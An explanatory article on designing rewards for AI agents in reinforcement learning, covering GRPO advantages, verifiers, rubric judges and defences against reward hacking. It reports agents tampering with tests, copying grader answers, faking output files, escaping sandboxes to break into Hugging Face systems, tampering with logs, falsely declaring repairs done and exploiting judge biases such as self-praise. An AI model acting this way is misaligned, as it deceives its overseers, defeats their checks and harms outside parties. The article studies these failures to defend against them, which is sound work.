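# Reward decomposition for AI agents: scoring results, steps, context use and rule-keeping, and resisting exploitation

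## How an AI agent is trained by reward, and the four things a reward can score

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. At each step it writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result, and chooses what to do next. Developers improve agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program, or much less often a person, scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This score is called the reward. Reward decomposition builds the reward from separate parts, each measuring a different property of the attempt, instead of using one number for the final result.

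Suppose a coding agent must fix a bug in a software repository. The program drops the last row whenever a user exports a table. The agent can open files, edit them and run commands. When it stops, tests that the agent cannot access are run on the repaired code to check whether the fix works. The agent's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, is too small to hold everything a long attempt produces. The machine also holds customer data, which the agent must never delete, whether or not it fixes the bug.

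### Runs and policies

A run, also called a trajectory, rollout or episode, is one complete attempt at a task, from the first command to the final answer. *Self-Credit* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, defines a run as a sequence of turns. Each turn contains the model's thinking, its action and the observation that the environment returns, except the last, which contains only thinking and a final answer. The whole sequence receives a single reward of 0 or 1. In the bug-fixing case, the first action might list the files in the repository, and the first observation would be that listing. The final answer is the finished patch, and the reward is 1 if the hidden tests pass.

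The policy is the model in training, treated as a rule for choosing the next action. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function from the history so far (every earlier action, observation and reward) to a probability for each possible next action. Because the model samples its actions from these probabilities, it can try to fix the same bug four times and produce four different runs. Training shifts the probabilities, so it can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already produces at least occasionally. If no run ever finds the faulty line, a reward for fixing it has no effect.

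### Turning scores into updates

The most common way to train agents on such rewards is group-relative training, or GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for mathematical reasoning. The procedure samples a group of runs of the same task, scores each one, and computes for each run an advantage:

advantage = (run's score − group's mean score) ÷ group's standard deviation

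(In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The update raises the probability of what the model wrote in runs with a positive advantage and lowers it in runs with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change any probability, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model.

Suppose four runs at the export bug score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful runs get an advantage of +1 and the failed runs get −1. The update makes the successful runs more likely and the failed ones less likely. If only one run succeeds, the mean falls to 0.25, and the successful run gets about +1.73 while each failed run gets about −0.58. A success therefore has a larger effect on the update when successes are rare. If all four runs fail or all four succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage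 is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

An older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward to expect, and measures each action against that prediction. GRPO drops the critic and uses the other runs in the group as the baseline, which saves a lot of memory. However, a run's score then has meaning only relative to the group, so GRPO reinforces a poor run if the others did worse. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs many more samples per task for this reason, and that it gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage.

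### Why one final score is too little for a long run

A single 0-or-1 reward works very well for short answers, but in long runs it becomes a sparse signal and is easier to cheat.

When reward is sparse, many groups of runs teach the agent nothing because every run in the group gets the same score. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026), a paper on agents that make real phone calls and handle support tickets, reports that groups of all failures dominate early in training on long tasks, and groups of all successes dominate once the agent has nearly mastered them. If the agent fixes a given bug 5% of the time, four independent runs all fail about 81% of the time, and eight all fail about 66% of the time. Some training methods discard such groups, which is tolerable when a run is a short maths answer but seriously wasteful when it takes an hour of computing or involves a phone call that nobody can replay.

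Groups with mixed results have a subtler problem, which is that every action in a run gets the same advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for dividing up credit, puts typical agent runs at 10 to over 100 turns and 100,000 to over 500,000 tokens; in one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the agent edits the wrong file at turn 3 and then takes sixty sensible actions, the update discourages those actions as much as the mistake. If a run succeeds despite twenty wasted turns, the update reinforces those turns too. Over enough groups the errors should partly cancel, since useful actions turn up more often in winning runs, but longer runs need more groups for this to happen. Deciding which actions deserve the credit or blame for a result is called credit assignment.

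The other difficulty is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says it occurs when training pushes the model towards outputs that raise the proxy used in training but lower the true objective, which nobody can compute directly.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a specification and visible tests and asked them to build software from scratch. One agent passed with a "compiler" that was actually a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs.

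Their benchmark has 30 tasks, from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, while a hidden set checks the same features in combination. Every model they tried could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the worst gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew with task size, from 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines to 100 on tasks over 25,000. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, however. Zhao and colleagues also count the whole gap as hacking, though some of it surely comes from agents that tried honestly but failed to make the features work together. The distinction hardly matters when choosing a reward, because a reward built on the visible tests scores hacking and honest failure the same.

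Longer tasks also give an agent more time to find shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes roughly eight tool calls without cheating. OpenAI's o3 listed the folder, found the grader's file of precomputed answers, and copied them out in two calls. Its answer was correct, so a score for the final result alone would have given it full marks. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, where each task needs the output of the one before, exploit rates generally rose with the length of the chain. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of hours-long software tasks, attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. Some took more than 30 steps to set up, which a short run would not have allowed. None earned any reward, so a well-defended test can block exploits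 even in long tasks.

Some of the newest models cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security startup Gray Swan measured hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 across 25 scenarios, while models from several other developers scored in double figures. These rates are for finished models, whereas a model still being trained on a flawed reward is under pressure to find the flaw.

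### The four terms

A designer can respond by scoring more than the final result. In the bug-fixing case, four things are worth scoring, and each catches something the others miss.

The outcome term scores the final result of a run, in this case with the hidden tests. It is the only term that can show that the export now works, because an agent can investigate carefully, remember everything, break no rules and still leave the bug in place.

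The process term scores the steps an agent takes, so it can distinguish a sound method from a lucky guess. One run might reproduce the bug, trace it to a loop that stops too early, and correct the loop, while another changes a number at random and happens to fix the bug. Both score 1 on the hidden tests. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in reasoning tasks, where checking only the final answer gives the same score to a valid derivation and a guess with made-up reasoning.

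The context term scores how the agent uses, keeps or condenses the information available to it. Suppose the bug report mentions at the start that the fault appears only in tables with an empty final column. Fifty turns later, that sentence has dropped out of the context window, or the agent left it out when it replaced its history with a summary (compaction). Each later edit looks reasonable given what remains in the window, so a judge of individual steps may find no fault. The hidden tests fail without showing why, and only a score for the use of information points to the lost sentence.

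The constraint term penalises breaking rules and exceeding a budget. If the agent deletes the customer data to free up disk space and then fixes the bug, the hidden tests still pass. Li and Shi call such rules "outcome-neutral" because keeping or breaking them does not change whether the agent completes the task. On their test tasks, agents trained only on the final result learned to complete the work but broke such rules in nearly every run. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated businesses, uses the term "false-pass" for a run that ends with the right records after a non-compliant procedure.

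The terms sometimes overlap. Running the tests before submitting could count as good method (process) or as following a standing instruction (constraint), and *CXBench* puts rule-keeping under process. In practice, the important thing is to score each behavior exactly once.

A summary reward is a single score for a whole run. It may be the sum of the four terms or one overall judgment, often from a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's work. An overall judgment can account for things that a list of parts leaves out, such as a patch that passes every test but changes far more code than the task requires. Basic GRPO needs one number per run, so trainers usually combine even a decomposed reward into a summary reward before the update.

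### What the parts add, and what they cost

Li and Shi discuss the case where all four runs in a group fail, using four failed attempts at a bug fix as their example. If the reward scores only the result, all four get the same score. If it also credits running the tests and penalises destructive commands or tampering with test files, the scores differ and the agent can again learn from the group.

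Now suppose two of the four failing runs reproduced the bug, and the reward gives 0.2 for that. The scores are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Those are the same advantages as when two runs fixed the bug. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the bonus, so in a group with no successes, a small partial credit affects the update as strongly as a full success would. *SEVA* (2026), a paper on training a fact-checking agent, describes the same effect as a benefit. Its reward has several components, and because the starting model made formatting errors 28% of the time, the formatting component alone kept the scores from tying. That keeps training going, but the model learns only formatting from such a group.

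Researchers were splitting rewards into parts long before language-model agents existed. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) gave each of several subagents its own reward and let a central arbitrator choose the action with the highest total predicted value. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) applied a similar split to the video game Ms. Pac-Man, with a separate reward for each pellet, fruit and ghost. Its agent scored 25,304 points, against 15,693 for a human player. Both methods kept a separate value estimate for each part, whereas GRPO has no value estimates and the parts are usually combined in the reward itself.

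The Ms. Pac-Man system also ran into a common problem with adding up rewards, which is that one part can outweigh the rest. Its scores began to fall partway through training. When only a few pellets remained on the screen, the penalty for touching ghosts outweighed everything else, and the agent became too cautious to finish the level until the researchers rescaled the parts of the reward.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take this objection further in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. They argue that every component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit, so a sparse reward is harder to hack. Their example is a boat-racing game that rewarded collecting items as well as winning. The agent circled one small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. Similarly, if the bug-fixing agent received a bonus each time it ran the repository's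 tests, it could keep running them without fixing anything.

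## Scoring the result

Even a reward with only one part can go wrong, because whatever scores the final result checks something narrower than the task. For agents, the scorer is usually a verifier, a program that checks the result against a fixed rule. A verifier costs little to run, so developers can use it on millions of attempts. Work that no program can check, such as a written report, goes to a model judge with a rubric, which is a list of criteria.

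### Four ways to check a result by program

Hidden tests are the standard way to score code. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers usually build such tasks. They search public repositories for a bug report and the change that fixed it, reset the repository to just before the fix, and give the agent the report. They then score the run with tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. This method needs a real fix with tests that cover it, and most of the work is getting an old version of the software to run again.

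Hidden tests miss whatever their writer didn't think to test. In *TMAX*, a project that trains small models to work in a terminal, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) had one language model write 14,601 tasks with verifiers and another check them for faults. The second model marked 76.4% of the verifiers as too weak to enforce a correct solution, 10.9% of the tasks as leaving the answer or the tests where the agent could read them, and only 7.7% of the tasks as clean. Those labels come from only one model, but training on repaired tasks instead of the originals raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of command-line tasks, from 59.8% to 65.6%. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the score rose only from 27.3% to 29.6%, a gain about the size of the measurement error.

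If the task changes records or settings instead of code, a program can compare the final state with a reference state. This is fast, but somebody has to know the correct end state, and an exact comparison rejects good answers that differ in trivial ways. Ivison and colleagues therefore use looser checks for some tasks. One check runs the agent's program and a reference program on many random inputs and requires the same outputs. Another requires a filter to block every file in a malicious set and none in a harmless set.

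A setting can also look right while the system is still broken. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), Fu, Drabla and colleagues ask agents to repair live business software and score how the software behaves afterwards. Their verifier keeps sending traffic for three minutes after the agent stops, and checks response times, error rates and the share of requests that succeed against limits measured on a healthy copy. Each run needs a fresh cluster of servers.

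A third method is to replay the delivered work in a clean environment. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automate this by running a reference solution once and recording which files it changes. After each agent run, they copy only those files into a new sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that contains the verifier. For the export bug, only the repaired source file would be copied, leaving behind any edited tests and any program the agent left running. The method needs a second sandbox for each run and a good list of files for each task. Valid solutions fail if the list is too short, and tampered files are copied too if it is too long. In one task, the automatic list covered the whole application folder, so an agent could still replace the genuine tests with its own.

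Finally, the verifier can give partial credit according to how close the result is to a reference answer. This separates failed runs from each other, but the scale needs care. Suppose the export should contain 1,000 rows and the bug drops the last one. If the score is the share of correct rows, an agent that does nothing gets 0.999. In a group of four runs, suppose one fixes the bug, two do nothing and one makes half the rows wrong. The scores are 1, 0.999, 0.999 and 0.5, and the GRPO advantages are about +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73, so the update reinforces doing nothing almost as strongly as fixing the bug. A simple correction is to measure improvement over the starting state, so that doing nothing scores 0 and the full fix scores 1.

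Pass-or-fail scoring, by contrast, can hide partial progress. Twelve of the 20 Incident-Arena tasks contain several faults. On these, Fu and colleagues found that agents made only part of the reference repair in 595 runs and none of it in 220. Of the partial repairs, 2.5% passed, and none of the other group did, so a binary score treats the two groups almost identically. But the agent declared the job complete in 549 of the 595 partial repairs, and partial credit would reward those declarations too. Thresholds are a compromise. Ivison and colleagues, for example, require a program to run at least 1.3 times faster, and raise or lower that number to adjust the difficulty.

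### Passing the check without doing the task

The most direct way to cheat is to tamper with the check. An agent can edit or delete tests, make a program stop early and report success, or change something the grader relies on. In an early version of one Incident-Arena task, the designers forgot to tell the agent what to submit. Claude Opus 5 found a way to run its own code on the grading machine, and attacked that machine instead of completing the task.

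Looking up the answer leaves the check intact. Gui gave coding models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, among them the Linux kernel, and ran each model three times per task. The sandbox had no network access, and Gui had removed every later version of the code from it, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model searched for one anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, and mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui sorts the attempts by severity:

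- Low: looking through the repository's history for versions newer than the bug.
- High: trying to recover deleted history from the version-control system's internal storage.
- Critical: searching the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests, or probing the limits of the sandbox.

The critical category is probably too broad, because it includes listing the installed libraries, which an honest engineer might do when software fails to build. Gui attributes the habit to training environments that leaked answers, but Gui trained no models, so the experiment can't confirm this.

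When a solution already exists, agents often seem to look it up. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an audit by the coding company Cursor, which had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repository tasks. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution.

An agent can also write the expected output by hand, as with the lookup-table "compiler" in SpecBench. Ivison and colleagues briefly checked their trained 9-billion-parameter model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found one case of this and one where the model looked up the answer. In the lookup case, the model was supposed to break a cipher by analysing its behaviour, but it read the secret key from the program's internal data. In its reasoning it wrote "My current solution cheats" and decided to fix it, then argued that the instructions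 didn't forbid the shortcut and submitted it. In the other case, the model had to extract figures from a set of documents and accidentally deleted the documents. It created placeholder files with the same names and typed in the figures it thought the verifier expected.

Both runs scored 0, so neither raised the model's benchmark result. But the check was light and covered only the finished model, so it can't show how often similar shortcuts earned reward during training.

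Temporary repairs are harder to separate from honest mistakes. An agent might restart a failing service, which clears the symptoms for an hour, without correcting the setting that causes the failure. Incident-Arena adds a safety gate to catch this. After the traffic test, the verifier restarts the service or triggers the fault again, then checks that the repair holds, that protected data is intact and that the agent made only permitted changes. The software recovered in 2,129 of the 3,000 runs, but 990 of those runs failed the safety gate, and a reward for recovery alone would have reinforced them. Many of the failures look like poor judgment rather than cheating, such as moving a maintenance job to another unsafe time.

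### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known case of an agent looking for an answer happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym. This benchmark measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access and got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal server that supplied software packages. They then inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the benchmark's solutions. They broke into parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July, with help from login credentials they found exposed online. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described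 the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym".

The technical report traces some of this behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. It exploited a weakness in the setup to get the original and copied it into its submission. The verifier compared results, so the copy matched and the run earned a positive reward. In another task, the agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the interface didn't allow this. It gave itself administrator access to the machine and changed the time there, which also earned a reward. OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that both cheating and this kind of probing had become more common over the training runs. This supports Gui's explanation more directly than Gui's own data does, although a rise during training doesn't prove that particular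 rewards caused it.

In early follow-up experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software it uses in its public products.

### Why impossible tasks do the most damage

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. During the incident, the agents left messages for one another on the package server, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. Some of the 198 may just be very hard, but the benchmark's creators believe a fraction are impossible.

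Training tasks can become impossible by accident, such as when a test contradicts the instructions, a file is missing, or a tool stops working. In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents, but the agent had no internet access. It tried to break into the package server to reach the documents.

Tasks that no honest attempt can pass are dangerous under outcome-only scoring with group-relative training, because the update can reinforce only cheating. Suppose one run in a group of 32 cheats successfully on such a task. The mean score is about 0.03 and the standard deviation about 0.17, so the cheating run gets an advantage of about +5.6 and each honest failure gets about −0.18. A correct report that the task can't be done counts as a failure, so the update discourages it. On a solvable task where 16 of the 32 runs pass, a successful cheat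 gets +1, which is also bad, but each honest pass gets +1 too.

Discarding groups of runs with identical scores keeps an impossible task out of training only until one run cheats successfully. The scores then differ, and the group goes into the update. Ivison and colleagues use this filter instead of checking in advance that every task is solvable, and about 40% of their groups score all zeros.

Researchers use this effect deliberately. ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses the benchmark to measure how often models hack after training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trains on 103 problems of this kind to produce models that hack, then studies what else changes in their behaviour.

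The harm an impossible task does depends on what earns the reward. Fu and colleagues altered one of their tasks so that an outside process restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs the agent reported that it had fixed the problem. Each time, it had tried a test that happened to succeed before the fault returned, so it was overconfident rather than dishonest. All 11 runs failed the checks on the software's behaviour, but a reward based on the agent's report would have counted them as successes.

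### Defences and their limits

An obvious precaution is to keep the check out of the agent's reach. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the sandbox contains no repository history after the starting point, and the grading criteria arrive only after the agent has finished. This works less well if the agent can submit several times and see the results. According to Rogero, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite.

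Isolating the grader means running it somewhere the agent can't change. Zeng and colleagues measured how much this helps on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They told strong models to earn the reward without doing the work, first on the original tasks, then with the grader in a separate sandbox, and then after a weaker model had repeatedly searched for exploits and repaired them. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, as percentages of attempts.

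| Version of the tasks | Normal attempts that pass | Cheating attempts that succeed | Cheating attempts that succeed when the model can read the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| Separate sandbox | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| Separate sandbox and repeated repair | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |

A separate sandbox cut successful cheating by more than half without harming normal attempts. It barely helped against a model that could read the verifier's code, and even repeated repair left successful cheating at 63.1%. Much of the protection therefore came from keeping the code secret. Training may weaken that protection, since a policy that makes thousands of attempts can learn about a verifier from the scores alone. The models were told to cheat, so these rates measure how weak the tasks are, not how often a model would cheat unprompted.

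Isolating the grader also can't help when the problem is in the work itself. *BenchShield* (2026) describes two runs on Terminal-Bench 3 that earned full reward from isolated graders. In one, the submitted code switched off a safety check that the grader relied on. In the other, the agent reached the correct answer by a forbidden method that left no trace in the final file.

Removing unsolvable tasks starts with two test runs per task. Fu and colleagues require that a scripted reference repair scores 1 and that an agent that does nothing scores 0, and they repeat both runs in every experiment. These runs show that the task has a solution, but not that the agent can reach it with its own tools, permissions and time limit. They wouldn't necessarily have caught the missing submission instructions either, since whoever writes the reference repair knows what to submit. In *BOXBOX* (2026), a reviewer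 accepts a task only if every check follows from the stated instructions and every stated requirement has a check.

OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it difficult to ensure that every problem in a large training run can be solved in the intended way. A developer could drop every task that no model has solved, but this would also remove the hard, valid tasks that a stronger model could learn from.

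The remaining defence is a separate review of how the agent got its result. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a training pipeline that cleans the environments before the run, blocks known cheating behaviour during it, and audits the commands, tool outputs and submitted solution afterwards. Runs with confirmed cheating don't enter training, and auditors can flag doubtful ones for further review.

The results of such reviews depend heavily on the reviewer. In Incident-Arena, a model judge gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more counts as an attempt, which includes questionable acts that mostly didn't affect the result, such as looking for solution files. A score of 0.85 or more counts as an exploit, meaning a strategy to pass the checks without making the intended repair. An exploit that also earns the reward counts as successful. Fu and colleagues compared four judges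 on the 2,272 runs that all four had scored. Claude Opus 5 rated 85.0% of the runs honest and none of them exploits. GPT-6 Astra, the judge used for the main results, rated 31.7% honest and 3.2% exploits. These two judges chose the same category for 44.4% of the runs, only slightly more than expected by chance.

The judges agreed better on how to rank the runs by suspicion, with a rank correlation of 0.63 (1 would mean the same order). Such a review can therefore help decide which runs a person should read first, but the runs excluded by a fixed cut-off would depend mainly on the choice of judge.

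An agent may also try to mislead the reviewer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, into the Hugging Face incident. The agents had a general method of cheating on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the results, partly by tampering with logs. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. A review can't be more reliable than the logs it uses, so the agent must not be able to tamper with the system that writes them.

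## Using a model as judge: itemised rubrics and single overall scores

A model judge receives the task, the agent's work and some instructions. It returns either one overall score, often between 0 and 1, or a verdict on each criterion in a rubric. In the second case, a formula combines the verdicts into a score. Either score can serve as the reward, but both contain errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

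### A rubric for the export bug

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore a repository and write a rubric for each bug before a judge scored any patch. The criteria cover where the patch makes changes, whether it does what the bug report asks, whether it avoids cheating and side effects, and how the code should behave when it runs. Essential criteria have a weight of 3, important ones 2, and nice-to-have ones 1. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the score is the total weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight of all criteria.

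Suppose the agent working on the export bug finds that the program exports to two formats, CSV and Excel. The table shows a short rubric and how three patches would score on it.

| Criterion | Weight | Empty patch | Fixes CSV only | Fixes nothing and edits unrelated files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSV exports include the last row | 3 | no | yes | no |
| Excel exports include the last row | 3 | no | no | no |
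| The patch changes only the export code | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| The patch leaves the existing tests intact | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| The patch adds no new libraries | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Exporting an empty table still works | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Score | 14 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.43 |

The empty patch beats the failed attempt because four of the six criteria reward avoiding harm, and an empty patch does no harm. If a group contains only runs like these two, GRPO reinforces doing nothing. Raghavendra and colleagues' data show a milder version, in which patches that failed the hidden tests usually kept their integrity marks and many scored 0.4 to 0.5 overall. One remedy is to count the last four criteria only if the patch fixes at least one format. Deleting tests would then need a separate penalty, because a failed patch would have no marks left to lose.

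Raghavendra and colleagues tested their rubrics by having a coding model write 16 patches for each of 500 real bugs and keeping the patch that scored highest. Choosing at random would have fixed 39.6% of the bugs, and always choosing the best patch would have fixed 65.6%. Choosing by a judge's single overall score fixed 50.2%, and choosing by the rubric fixed 54.2%. Itemising may explain only part of the rubric's advantage, because the agent that wrote the rubric had explored the repository, while the overall judge saw only the bug report and the patch.

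Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, refined the method by asking for criteria that any correct fix could meet and hiding the weights from the judge so that they couldn't sway its verdicts. On 7,291 patches with known test results, the score ranked a passing patch above a failing one for the same bug about 83% of the time. A typical rubric cost $0.25 to write, and judging a patch cost half a cent. Some disagreements between the score and the tests came from tests that didn't match the task. In others, the judge had missed a defect that stopped the code from running, which is easy to overlook when only reading the code.

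### Agent-RRM: one score for a whole run

A judge can also score a whole run instead of the finished patch. The rubrics in *SWE-TRACE* (2026), for example, can include criteria for staying within a step budget and not repeating useless checks. In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead trained a judge to give each run a single overall score. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Agent-RRM, reads the agent's reasoning and tool calls, then writes an analysis of the run, a short critique addressed to the agent, and a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the reasoning and tool use. It never sees the correct answer. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, annotated the training data, which consisted of runs by a mixture of agents, so Agent-RRM probably inherited some of that model's biases.

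Fan and colleagues tried three ways of using these outputs:

- Reagent-C uses only the critique and involves no training. The agent attempts the task, reads the critique and tries again.
- Reagent-R uses only the score. The reward is 1 or 0 for the correctness of the final answer, plus 0.3 times the score.
- Reagent-U uses both. The agent makes a first attempt and a revised one after each critique. All the attempts go into one group, with the same reward formula as Reagent-R. After training, the agent works without critiques.

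The table gives the percentage of correct answers on general assistant tasks (GAIA), questions about websites (WebWalkerQA), deep search (xbench) and competition mathematics (AIME 2024). All five versions use Qwen3-8B.

| Version | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | xbench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.4 | 29.0 | 9.0 | 46.7 |
| Reagent-C | 25.2 | 35.5 | 15.0 | 56.7 |
| Trained on correctness alone | 34.0 | 43.5 | 32.0 | 50.0 |
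| Reagent-R | 36.9 | 45.3 | 41.0 | 53.3 |
| Reagent-U | 43.7 | 46.2 | 43.0 | 60.0 |

Adding the score to the reward helped on all four benchmarks, but some of the gains are small. Reagent-R solved three more of the 103 tasks in this version of GAIA than the agent trained on correctness alone, and one more of the 30 AIME problems. The gains on xbench and from Reagent-U on GAIA are more convincing.

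It is harder to tell how much the critiques contribute. In one example, the agent had to find Encyclopaedia Britannica's figure for the explosive force of the 1908 Tunguska event. It guessed from search results, and the critique pointed out that it had never opened the Britannica page. On the second attempt it opened the page and got the right answer. In another example, the agent wrongly divided by the number of painters. The critique mentioned only a missing print statement, but the second attempt was still correct. The benchmark results don't include an agent that tries again without a critique, so part of Reagent-C's gain may come from the second attempt alone.

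The factor of 0.3 limits the judge's contribution to 0.3, so a correct run always scores higher than a wrong one. However, when every run in a group fails or every run succeeds, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the factor, and the judge's score alone decides which runs the update reinforces. The factor does matter in groups with mixed results. Performance was best with factors from 0.2 to 0.4 and fell slightly at 0.5.

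### Why training amplifies a judge's bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is random error in the judge's scores. It slows learning but mostly averages out over thousands of runs, because no behaviour reliably benefits from it. Bias is a systematic preference for features that don't make the work better, such as length or flattery. A phrase that raises the score on one task will probably raise it on the next, and adding a phrase is much easier than improving an answer.

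Suppose four answers deserve 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and the judge adds 0.5 to the last one because it contains self-praise. The scores become 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The worst answer then gets a normalised advantage of about +1.7, and the best gets about −0.15. The update therefore reinforces self-praise and slightly discourages the best answer.

Researchers normally don't know the true quality of an answer, so they can't see when a policy begins to exploit a judge's bias. Wang and colleagues solved this by adding a known bias. One judge scored the answers normally, and a second added 0.5 if it found a particular feature. They tested four features: specific words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on an instruction-following dataset and a health dataset, for eight runs in total.

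Hacking appeared in six of them, with the total reward still rising while the normal judge's score levelled off or fell. The hacking began between step 68 (blessings, health) and step 478 (self-praise, instructions). The policy tended to find a feature sooner if good answers already contained it early in training, probably because the update reinforced the feature along with the good work. Features usually spread quickly once the policy had found them. The exception was the format, which Qwen3-4B could produce only 66% of the time even when asked to.

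On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the original model scored 42.8. Training without an added bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with a reward for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that uses the training logs to find when hacking began. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, proposed a shortcut, counted how often it occurred, and narrowed down when it began to spread. The best version's estimates were on average 20 steps from the reference point. Simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. These figures don't measure false alarms, because all six runs contained hacking, and they may not carry over to a real judge, which has many biases at once.

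### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

A rubric can also leave out something important, even if the judge applies it correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated this problem from judge error in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers on the same rubrics, but its grades did not count towards the reward.

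The exploitation rate measures errors by the training judge. It covers the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met since the previous check, 25 steps earlier, and is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

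The errors fell into three groups of similar size: crediting a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, accepting claims that the answer only implied, and accepting something on the right topic that was not the required point. Both judges made the same kinds of error, but the weak one made about seven times as many. Splitting compound criteria should help with the first kind. For example, if a single criterion requires both CSV and Excel exports to work, a judge may credit a patch that fixes only one.

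The stronger judge did not solve the second problem. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. When the same three models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Model judges often favour long answers, so that bias is unlikely to explain their preference for the original model's shorter answers.

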